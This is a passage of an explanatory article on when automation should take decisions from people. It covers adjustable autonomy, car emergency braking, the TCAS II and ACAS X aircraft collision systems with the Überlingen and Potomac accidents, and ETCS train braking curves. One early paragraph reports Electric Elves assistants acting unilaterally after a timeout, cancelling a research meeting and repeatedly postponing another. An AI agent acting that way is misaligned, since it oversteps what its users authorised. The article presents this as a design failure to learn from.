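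A laboratory experiment on a simulated heating plant gave a similarly mixed result. Thirty students dealt with leaking and broken pipes, with warnings that were correct in 100%, 90% or 70% of cases. They had to give every command in one mode, while in the other the computer could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down on its own. There were far more accidents when the computer could not act. But people helped to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, and they lost less water than the computer when the fault was small and the warnings were reliable. The computer did better with severe faults, which fits the cost calculation because a severe fault makes *L* larger relative to the cost of an unnecessary shutdown.

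### Buying time before taking over

A machine can also change the situation so that the person has longer to decide. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) calls a planned sequence of handovers and such changes a *transfer-of-control strategy*. In its notation, H means a human has the decision, A means the software agent decides, and D means an action that relieves the time pressure but has some drawback. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the person and decides on its own if there is no answer within five minutes. Under HDA, it asks, acts to gain time, and decides only if there is still no answer. Both strategies resemble a time-limited veto, because a person who stays silent loses the decision.

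Scerri and colleagues developed this approach after failures in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that arranged meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. The first version used decision trees, trained on users' earlier choices, to make decisions and to determine when to ask the user. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

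The stakes were low, but the fault in the design would be serious anywhere. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so a fixed five-minute limit that gave desk users a fair chance to answer gave handheld users almost none. The limit also ignored how good the assistant's own decision would be. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for planning actions when their results are uncertain, which weighs the probability of an answer against the harm from waiting, delaying and deciding wrongly. Users could also forbid particular actions.

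Under their rule, the agent should take over once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If the cost of waiting rises at a steady rate and the person is equally likely to answer at any moment, waiting never becomes less worthwhile, and the agent should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. The agent should therefore take over only if the cost starts to rise faster, as it does near a last safe moment, or the person becomes less likely to answer. A large total cost of delay does not justify a takeover by itself.

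Giving a person more time helps most when they have a moderate chance of responding. It helps little if they are about to respond anyway or can't be reached. In an invented example, a reactor alarm is real in 30% of cases, and the loss is 1,000 for an accident and 200 for a needless shutdown. The operator always recognises a false alarm, has 10 seconds to act, and has a median response time of 10 seconds with a *σ* of 0.6. Automatic shutdown is slightly better than a warning here, with an expected loss of 140 instead of 150.

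Now suppose that reducing the flow into the reactor gives the operator ten more seconds but adds 20 to the loss. The expected loss from warning the operator falls to 57, including that 20. A second ten seconds, which adds another 20, reduces the expected loss to 50, but a third increases it to 63. The best design is therefore to give the operator 20 more seconds and leave the decision with them, although comparing only warning and shutdown would have favoured automatic shutdown.

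A car can give the driver more time by braking gently while it warns. At 72 km/h and 50 metres from an obstacle, the driver in the first example has 1.25 seconds to begin full braking. If the car slows at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it gives the warning, the driver has 2.45 seconds, which is enough for someone who needs two seconds but not for someone who needs 2.7. If the warning is false, gentle braking is also less dangerous than full braking. A ship's crew can't slow an incoming missile, which is another reason automatic action is harder to get right in missile defence.

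### Drivers accept braking but resist a blocked lane change

Automatic braking does something the driver has failed to do, but a machine can also stop a driver from doing something unsafe. In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer first checks whether the driver intends to change lanes and then whether the lane is safe. It has to infer the intention early, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, which is much less reliable than detecting whether someone is braking.

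Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways for a car to intervene. With *hard protection*, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. With *soft protection*, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right, because soft protection and warnings work only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. When the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, which could be dangerous if the driver is swerving to avoid something.

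The independence assumption matters more here than in the braking case. If the driver does not intend to change lanes and the next lane is clear, the computer intervenes only if it gets both facts wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan treat the chance of this as negligible. With error rates of 5% and 2%, it is 0.1% if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 2% if they tend to occur together. Heavy traffic might cause both errors by making drivers check their mirrors more often and by confusing the sensors. If the protection is silent, drivers may never notice these interventions, because they feel the protection only when they steer.

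Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. The computer never made a mistake, so false activations can't explain the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but dislike one that prohibits what they want to do. Inagaki writes in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011) that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it prevents fewer accidents. People might feel differently about either kind of intervention after a real car had braked unnecessarily.

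### Must a person keep final authority?

Many aviation specialists believe that people must have final authority over automation because they are responsible for safety. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out automatic emergency braking. An amendment in force since 2016 allows driver-assistance systems that meet international vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off.

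Inagaki and Sheridan reply that the principle assumes a person who can act. If someone correctly understands the danger but has too little time to respond, leaving them in charge doesn't prevent the accident, and blaming them afterwards may be unfair. This is a good argument for the last second before a collision, but a weak one when the person still has time. It also doesn't establish who is responsible if the machine brakes for no reason.

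A more practical objection is that the machine may fail. Operators who can't rely on it may have to watch it constantly, which adds to their work just when they most need relief. Nobody can usefully watch over emergency braking, because the whole intervention lasts a few seconds, so whoever approves the system has to establish its reliability before it goes into service.

Drivers may also become careless. Japanese regulators worried about this, so for years emergency braking systems in Japan were designed only to reduce the damage in a collision, not to avoid it. Inagaki argued that drivers rarely see such a system operate and gain nothing by risking their lives to rely on it for a few seconds. A government task force accepted the argument in 2011 and allowed systems designed to avoid collisions. But the argument covers only the emergency itself. Drivers who believe the car will brake if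 necessary may look at their phones more often throughout the journey, and they do gain something from that.

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, objects to aviation treating autonomy as something that "grabs the controls" while people become passive overseers. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, she argues that people and machines should work as interdependent teams. Her criticism is mainly about how they divide the work over a whole flight, and a machine that takes over for two seconds could still be part of such a team. It would have to make clear what it was doing and why, so that the pilot could take back control without first working out what had happened.

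An override can preserve a person's final authority without making the machine wait for approval. A driver can cancel unwanted braking and override soft protection. This reduces safety only a little if people use the override mainly when the machine is wrong, but an alarmed driver may also use it when the machine is right. A crew can stop a missile fired by mistake only if they have time to recognise the mistake and the override takes effect before impact. If there isn't enough time, they can exercise authority only in advance, by limiting what the system may fire at.

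## Collision warnings between aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks imminent, instructs them to climb or descend. In most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they must follow the instruction even if it contradicts an air traffic controller. TCAS II uses fixed rules rather than a learned model.

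### Dividing distance by closing speed

About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply automatically, usually with the aircraft's altitude, and TCAS II calculates distance and closing speed from successive replies. An aircraft without a working transponder is invisible to it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, credits John Morrell of the company Bendix with the idea of measuring the danger in seconds instead of miles. The system calculates two times:

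time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

time to equal height = height difference / vertical closing speed.

The first of these times equals the time to impact only if the aircraft are on course to collide. TCAS II normally gives an alert only when both times are below a threshold. The first alert, a *traffic advisory*, is a voice saying "Traffic, traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. The second is a *manoeuvre advisory* (officially a "resolution advisory"), such as "Climb, climb". The thresholds depend on the aircraft's own altitude.

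| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Manoeuvre advisory | Minimum distance for manoeuvre advisory (nautical miles) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 | 400 |
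| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 700 |

Longer thresholds give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts, especially at low altitude near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at 8,000 feet and closing at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. The traffic advisory comes 40 seconds before they would meet, when they are 5.3 nautical miles apart. The manoeuvre advisory comes 25 seconds before they would meet, when they are 3.3 nautical miles apart.

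TCAS II assumes that a pilot begins to respond within 5 seconds, then accelerates upward or downward at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, which takes about 3 seconds. In the example, this response gains about 460 feet before the closest approach, more than the target of 350 feet. To gain 350 feet, the climb must start at least 15.5 seconds or so before the closest approach. A pilot who takes 9 seconds to respond therefore still just achieves the target separation, even if the other aircraft does nothing.

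If the other aircraft changes course, TCAS II may strengthen its instruction to a climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute. Its calculations then allow the pilot only 2.5 seconds to respond, presumably because the pilot is already flying the first manoeuvre.

### Where the estimate fails

Dividing distance by closing speed is a poor way to estimate time to impact when aircraft converge slowly. If two aircraft on almost parallel courses are half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, the estimate is 90 seconds. It doesn't fall to 25 seconds until they are about 260 metres apart, and by then a slight turn by either pilot could cause a collision within seconds.

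The designers' remedy was a minimum distance at which the alert comes regardless of closing speed. If *r* is the distance, *c* the closing speed and *D* the minimum distance, the usual form of the corrected estimate is

(*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *c*).

This reaches zero when the aircraft are still *D* apart. With the 0.55-mile minimum from the table, the slow pair get a manoeuvre advisory at 0.62 nautical miles. The correction barely affects the fast pair, whose advisory comes at 3.4 nautical miles instead of 3.3. The vertical estimate has the same weakness, so a small height difference (600 to 800 feet for a manoeuvre advisory) can also satisfy TCAS II's vertical test in place of a short time.

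The estimate also assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line. An airliner may be climbing at 2,500 feet per minute and about to level off 1,000 feet below another, as its controller instructed. At high altitude the threshold is 35 seconds, and at that rate the airliner would climb about 1,460 feet in that time. The crew can therefore get a manoeuvre advisory before they have begun to level off, although nobody has made a mistake. At 1,500 feet per minute, the airliner would climb only 875 feet in 35 seconds, and it never gets that close to the other aircraft. Rosenkrans (2011) reports in *Appreciating Value* that regulators ask pilots to climb or descend no faster than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 2,000 feet before their assigned altitude, particularly when they know of traffic at the next one.

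Suchy (2024) points out in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* that such alerts can be judged unnecessary only in hindsight. TCAS II has no information about the pilots' or controllers' intentions, and the climbing crew might have forgotten to level off.

### Who gives the orders

Controllers normally keep aircraft apart. A traffic advisory doesn't change that, and pilots may not manoeuvre because of it. Once a manoeuvre advisory sounds, pilots must follow it even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association. They must also tell the controller, who then has to stop giving that aircraft instructions. Until the pilots report the advisory, the controller usually doesn't know about it and may keep giving instructions that they are no longer allowed to follow. Authority returns to the controller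 with the message "Clear of conflict", and the crew then return to the altitude the controller assigned.

A manoeuvre advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions but not over warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground. Pilots can switch manoeuvre advisories off in advance, for example when approaching closely spaced parallel runways in good visibility. A crew that doesn't respond to an advisory effectively takes over responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft, according to the FAA guidance that Rosenkrans describes. The crew must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

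That prohibition is strict because two aircraft with TCAS II coordinate their manoeuvres. The first to detect the threat chooses a direction and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. A pilot who descends when instructed to climb therefore flies towards the height where the other pilot has been told to go.

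### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

This happened at night near Überlingen, in southern Germany, when a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

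| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew start to descend; TCAS II: "Climb" | TCAS II: "Descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS II: "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report their descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS II: "Increase climb" | |

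The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot, who had no official role on that flight, said the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls then briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. But the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. Neither crew reported an advisory to the controller until 13 seconds before the collision, when the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending because of TCAS II.

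The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below their starting altitude. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing obeyed TCAS II, the gap would have been larger. The crews would have avoided the collision if both had followed only the controller or only TCAS II, even though the controller had intervened too late to maintain the required separation.

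The BFU named the crew's descent against the advisory and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. It also found that the rules on TCAS II from the international aviation body ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had 36 seconds to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller, a question the rules should have settled beforehand. Staffing also contributed, because the Zurich centre had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested.

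Engineers also changed the system so that it no longer relied on both crews to obey. In a near-collision over Japan in 2001, a pilot had likewise flown against the advisory. The version in use at the time could reverse an instruction, but not reliably when both aircraft were climbing or descending together. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, detects this situation and can instruct the complying pilot to go the other way.

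### How often pilots comply

FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS II would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. The estimate depends on pilots responding in the way the system was designed for.

Many pilots don't comply with manoeuvre advisories from the collision avoidance system TCAS, according to *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). Michalski and Drozdowski, who work for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. They used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Airline pilots generally complied better than cargo, business and military pilots, but compliance did not differ significantly between aircraft types.

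In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, a shorter article about the study, Drozdowski and Michalski report that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories and did not follow, or flew opposite to, 58%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

Timing partly explains the lower figure. TCAS II assumes that a pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate, so a pilot who does exactly that has not quite complied after 8 seconds. The radar data also update only every 4 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that gives pilots credit for a manoeuvre in progress.

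The worst results were for "climb" and "descend" instructions, and timing can't explain them. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports from the same research that compliance with these instructions never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that as many as 22% of reactions were in the wrong direction. These instructions matter most in a real emergency, but they are a minority of manoeuvre advisories. In US monitoring, according to Suchy, about 55% of such advisories require the pilot only to keep to the current vertical speed.

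The FAA was more optimistic in 2011, when it considered failures to respond very rare and credited better training and software. By failures it mostly meant crews who did nothing, responded late or went the wrong way, whereas the European researchers also counted manoeuvres that were too weak. Their broader count may explain part of the difference, but it hardly explains a wrong-way rate of up to 22%.

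Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in only 68% of experimental runs, but complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average. A brief lapse can therefore be enough to count a pilot as non-compliant. The timing of the lapse matters, because a few seconds of non-compliance reduces vertical separation more at the start of an advisory than at the end.

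Better wording can help pilots comply. Earlier versions of TCAS II used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". Training improved compliance in Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

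Airbus offers a function that links TCAS II to the autopilot and to the display that guides a pilot flying by hand. The A380 and A350 can fly the avoidance manoeuvre without any action by the pilots. Airbus chose this partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly, according to a news report carried by the aviation site 50skyshades.

This resembles Inagaki's level 6.5, where the machine acts as soon as it announces what it is going to do. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but they no longer have to respond for the manoeuvre to begin. In the 480-knot example, removing the 5-second delay adds about 125 feet of separation. A designer could instead use those 5 seconds to wait for better evidence and give fewer unnecessary alerts, but the same alert thresholds must also work for aircraft that pilots fly by hand.

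In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automation made full compliance more common, but in climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude, pilots complied for a much smaller share of the time. Perhaps they intervened because climbing through that altitude looked wrong. Intervening would be understandable, but dangerous if the other aircraft was already descending.

### Why the advisories stop near the ground

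TCAS II stops giving "descend" instructions below about 1,100 feet above the ground. It stops giving any manoeuvre advisories below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Below these limits, the pilots keep full authority, even though they have less time than at higher altitudes, because the designers expected too many false alerts.

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter at night, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, close to the 20 seconds in the table. TCAS did not issue a manoeuvre advisory because the jet was below 900 feet. The helicopter had no TCAS.

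Nineteen seconds would have been enough for a climb, but not necessarily for the pilots to find the helicopter by sight. They were turning towards the runway at night, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The "Traffic, traffic" alert also doesn't include the traffic's position, so they had to look at a display before they knew where to look outside. The NTSB considers it unlikely that they had the capacity for a focused search. In its simulation, a newer type of traffic display would have given them the helicopter's direction, height and distance 59 seconds before the collision, and again at 35 seconds.

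The NTSB concluded that TCAS II had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its alert criteria and altitude limits, and listed the limitations of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. The main causes included a helicopter route too close to the approach path and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

The limits were originally needed because aircraft waiting to take off triggered manoeuvre advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders have partly removed this reason, since they can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody has lowered the limits.

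MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the Washington encounter with different limits and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Allowing manoeuvre advisories down to 300 feet reduced this risk by more than 65%. The simulated pilots followed every advisory after 5 seconds, so real crews would probably have benefited less. But the jet's airline trained its pilots to respond promptly, and the NTSB thought this crew would probably have complied.

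Lower limits would also produce more alerts where aircraft routinely pass close to each other. About 15 manoeuvre advisories a month already occurred within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National, and crews approaching the airport received a series of false ones in March 2025. An unnecessary climb during landing usually leads only to a second approach, but it also sends the aircraft into airspace that others may be using. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first evaluate whether lower limits are feasible, and require them only if they prove safe.

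### ACAS X and the cost of waiting

The NTSB wants the new limits in ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II. The designers of ACAS X assign a penalty to each undesirable outcome, with a very high penalty for a near-collision and much lower ones for giving, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works out in advance which choice has the lowest expected penalty in each possible situation, so ACAS X has no fixed time at which it gives a manoeuvre advisory.

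A situation, or state *s*, consists mainly of the height difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and any advisory already in force. For each state and each possible advisory *a* (including none), the computer calculates

cost(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost of *a* + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × lowest cost from *s′*.

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the situation will be *s′* one second later, allowing for unpredictable changes in both aircraft's vertical speed and for pilots who respond late. The sum runs over all the states that could follow. The computer uses dynamic programming, starting at the moment of closest approach, where the cost depends only on whether the aircraft are too close, and working backwards one second at a time.

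The result is a large table of costs. In flight, ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory in the states that fit its measurements, weights those costs by how likely each state is, and selects the advisory with the lowest average.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10 (the numbers are invented). If ACAS X gives an advisory 30 seconds before a possible collision, the risk of a near-collision is 0.05%, so the expected penalty is 10 + 5 = 15. Waiting another second raises the risk to 0.06%, but the chance of needing an advisory later is only 30%, so the expected penalty is 6 + 3 = 9 and ACAS X would wait. At 20 seconds, the risk is 0.1% with an immediate advisory and 0.2% with a delay, and the chance of needing an advisory later has risen to 80%. The expected penalty is now 20 for giving the advisory and 28 for waiting, so ACAS X would give it.

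ACAS X calculates the previous section's trade-off between waiting and acting separately for every situation. It can therefore wait longer when the other aircraft may still level off, and act earlier when delay is dangerous. But the penalties its designers choose now determine when the pilots get an instruction, and a table with a vast number of entries is harder to check than seven rows of thresholds.

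The ACAS X table comes from planning with a probabilistic model that engineers specified. The table is complete before takeoff, and ACAS X does not learn in flight, although the NTSB describes the logic as based partly on machine learning.

FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS II. The studies used simulations based on real encounters. In the simulations of the Washington collision, ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but gave no manoeuvre advisory, because it has the same altitude limits as TCAS II. With the limit lowered to 300 feet, ACAS Xa reduced the near-collision risk by more than 90%.

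No ACAS Xa system was in service by January 2026, although the standard had been ready since 2018. European regulators didn't recognise it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they couldn't certify for Europe. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep making existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa. The NTSB has recommended such a rule for new and existing airliners. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would require the FAA to study lower altitude limits for ACAS Xa, but the NTSB says this does not fully implement its recommendations.

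Other versions extend the method to aircraft that TCAS II doesn't suit. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, was still in draft in January 2026. In the Washington simulations, fitting it to the helicopter reduced the near-collision risk by more than half without any change to the jet's equipment. ACAS Xu, for large uncrewed aircraft, can call for turns as well as climbs and descents, and the aircraft can carry them out automatically. Waiting for a remote pilot's approval uses up time that an onboard pilot would have, because the advisory and the reply must both travel over a radio link. If the link fails, nobody can approve the manoeuvre or stop it. RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published the standard for ACAS Xu in 2020 and one for small drones, ACAS sXu, in 2022, but routine use can come years after a standard is published, as it did with ACAS Xa.

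## Train protection and braking curves

A train can't climb or swerve to avoid a collision, but it can stop, and a stopped train is usually safe. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on this. Trackside equipment sends each train a limit on how far it may go, and an onboard computer calculates whether the train can still stop before that point. If the driver brakes too late, the computer applies the brakes. ETCS follows fixed rules and uses no learned model.

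### Working back from the stopping point

The calculation starts at the stopping point and runs backwards, as ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the European Union's railway agency, explains. The computer first predicts how the train's speed would fall with distance under emergency braking, so that it reaches zero at the stopping point. At a constant deceleration *a*, a train at speed *v* needs *v²/2a* metres, as a car does. But a train's brakes don't work equally well at all speeds, and the slope of the track changes, so ETCS joins together several short curves, each with its own deceleration:

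deceleration = guaranteed deceleration of the brakes at that speed + effect of the slope at that place.

The second term is negative when the track runs downhill.

The brakes also take time to reach full force. The computer adds the distance the train covers in that time, including any acceleration it has measured, and allows for the train going slightly faster than its sensors show. This gives the emergency brake limit, which the agency calls "the point beyond which ETCS will bypass the human in charge". The computer recalculates this limit several times a second.

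The driver gets several chances to brake before the train reaches that point. A train that doesn't slow down crosses these limits in order:

1. At the *indication* limit, the display tells the driver to start braking.
2. At the *permitted speed* limit, the train is going faster than the driver should allow at that place, and the display makes this more noticeable.
3. At the *warning* limit, the driver also hears an alarm.
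4. At the *service brake* limit, ETCS applies the normal brakes in full. This limit is optional, and its purpose is to avoid frequent emergency braking, which can damage the train and the track.
5. At the *emergency brake* limit, ETCS applies the emergency brakes.

### What the brakes can guarantee

ETCS is responsible only for commanding the brakes in time. The train stops in time only if it slows at least as fast as the computer predicted, so engineers reduce the nominal performance of the brakes by two correction factors:

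guaranteed deceleration = *A* × *D* × (*W* + *k*(1 − *W*)).

*A* is the nominal deceleration under emergency braking, with all brakes working. The dry-rail factor *D* allows for worn or failed parts and for variation among brake pads and among cylinders. Engineers can find it by simulating many emergency stops and choosing a deceleration that the train will reach with very high probability. The wet-rail factor *W* comes from tests on track with reduced grip, because braking on wet rails is very hard to model. The weight *k* is 0 if ETCS should assume wet rails and 1 if it should ignore the wet-rail factor.

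In the agency's example of a high-speed train, *D* is about 0.8, *W* is 0.893 and *k* is 0, so the guaranteed deceleration is about 71% of the nominal one. If the nominal deceleration were 1.1 metres per second squared at every speed, the train would stop from 300 km/h on the example's 1% downhill slope in about 3.5 km with its nominal brakes and in about 5 km with the guaranteed deceleration. Most trains that ETCS stops would therefore come to rest more than a kilometre early, because ETCS intervenes well before the last moment when braking would still stop them safely.

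The value of *D* in this example corresponds to a confidence level of 99.9999999%, meaning one emergency stop in a billion on dry rails would fall short of the assumed deceleration. The agency warns against confusing this with the target for the ETCS equipment on the train, which may fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours. Neither figure covers rails more slippery than the test track.

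### A fast train and a slow one

The table compares the agency's high-speed train with its slowest freight train, whose braking force takes much longer to build up. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | High-speed train | Freight train |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Distance from indication to stopping point | 7,513 m | 2,189 m |
| From indication to permitted speed limit | 9 s (750 m) | 19.7 s (547 m) |
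| From permitted speed limit to emergency brake limit | 4 s (333 m) | 4 s (111 m) |
| Emergency brake build-up time | 2.5 s | 12.8 s |
| Distance from emergency brake limit to stopping point | 6,430 m | 1,531 m |
| Time to cover that distance without braking | 77 s | 55 s |

A car's emergency braking typically starts a second or two before impact, whereas ETCS acts about a minute before the train would reach the stopping point. The high-speed driver gets the indication 90 seconds before the stopping point and the freight driver 79 seconds before, although the two trains' distances from that point differ greatly.

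The time set aside for the driver accounts for 14% of the high-speed train's distance and 30% of the freight train's. Of the freight train's 19.7 seconds, 15.7 allow for the slow build-up of the normal brakes and only 4 are a fixed allowance, so the larger share doesn't mean that the freight driver needs longer to react.

ETCS gives every driver the same 4 seconds between the permitted speed limit and the emergency brake limit, although response times vary widely. This is less of a problem than it would be in an aircraft, because if a driver needs longer, the train makes an unnecessary emergency stop but doesn't collide.

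### Who sets the margins

In the European Union, different organisations run the trains and manage the track, and ETCS divides responsibility for the margins between them. The train operator supplies the nominal deceleration and both correction factors. The track manager supplies the slopes, chooses the confidence level and sets the weight *k*. The ETCS specification fixes the driver's time allowances and limits the error in measured speed.

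The default values are cautious. ERA's (2024) handbook for its braking-curve calculator gives a default confidence level of 99.9999999% and a default *k* of 0. In the simplified example, changing *k* to 1 would shorten the stopping distance by about 600 metres. Track managers can choose different values, so a train's limits may change when it crosses a border.

This division works well for trains whose make-up is known in advance. A freight train may have different wagons every day, so the driver or other staff enter a single figure for its braking power, and ETCS converts this into a deceleration. The track manager then supplies correction factors that apply to all such trains. The agency points out that these factors may have to suit the train with the least reliable brakes, and that nobody has quantified how reliable the resulting curve is. In its example of a three-coach passenger train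 at 160 km/h, the indication comes 2,107 metres before the stopping point with the train's own brake data and 2,464 metres before it with the conversion.

Wide margins reduce the number of trains a line can carry. To run at full speed without an instruction to brake, a train must stay at least the indication distance behind the point it may not pass, which depends on the position of the train ahead. At 300 km/h, the high-speed train covers its indication distance of 7,513 metres in 90 seconds. Signalling delays and the length of the track sections add to the time needed between trains. Another kilometre of margin would add 12 seconds. If trains had been running every three minutes, this would reduce the line's capacity from 20 trains an hour to fewer than 19.

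ETCS recovers some capacity by treating each train separately. With lineside signals, every driver starts braking at the same place, so trains with poor brakes have to run more slowly. ETCS lets those trains run at full line speed and start braking earlier.

### Trains that are already braking

ETCS calculates its limits as if the train will keep its current speed until the brakes take effect, even if the driver is already braking. As a result, it can intervene against a train that is braking gently and would stop 30 metres short of its stopping point, according to *ETCS Braking curves* by the Czech signalling company AŽD.

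Suppose a freight train is slowing at 0.3 metres per second squared, on course to stop 20 metres before its stopping point. Its emergency brakes take 13 seconds to build up and then guarantee 0.5 metres per second squared. At 90 km/h, the train is 1,062 metres from the stopping point. ETCS would apply the emergency brakes at 950 metres, so it doesn't intervene. At 60 km/h, the train is 483 metres away, but the limit at that speed is 495 metres. ETCS has already applied the emergency brakes, even though the driver was braking hard enough to stop in time.

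*ETCS Braking curves* (Marek, 2024) describes two remedies. The first assumes a shorter brake build-up time when a train has to lose only a little speed, because it may reach its target speed before the brakes are at full force. The European rules of 2023 include this change. The second would use the train's measured deceleration and move the limits closer to the stopping point if the train is braking enough. That proposal was still awaiting a European decision in September 2024, and Marek tentatively suggested 2027 for it.

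AŽD argues that the second change would increase capacity and probably safety, because drivers would less often need functions that weaken the supervision. But if the driver in the example released the brakes at 60 km/h, the train would need up to 495 metres to stop and would have only 483. The designers therefore have to decide how much of the measured deceleration to count on.

ETCS also assumes that the whole train is on the worst gradient found anywhere beneath it. In *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*, presented at a 2024 workshop, Marek and Bartholomeus asked how to avoid this assumption and how to handle slippery rails better.

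### Why stopping early is cheap, and when it isn't

A needless stop causes some delay and wear, while a collision can kill dozens of people. By the threshold worked out earlier, ETCS can therefore intervene even when a collision is very unlikely. It only needs to establish that the train might pass a point it has no permission to pass, not that another train is in the way.

Stopping is not always safe, however. Passengers may be unable to escape from a train that stops in a burning tunnel. ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for drivers, lists display symbols for places where trains should not stop and for safe stopping areas in tunnels. A driver may also be able to override a passenger's emergency alarm and continue to a better place to stop. Stopping is also more disruptive when it affects many trains at once, as it did when unauthorised emergency-stop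 signals were sent in Poland.

A safety reaction can prevent a train from moving even when nothing is wrong. ETCS reads the train's position from transponders between the rails, and a large metal object under the antenna can cause the same alarm as a broken reader. ERA's *Other procedures (OTH)* describes a function in the newest version of ETCS that lets the driver suppress the reaction to this alarm so that the train can move. The suppression ends after 300 metres at most, and drivers should use it only with authorisation, because it would also hide a real fault.

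#### Handing back control

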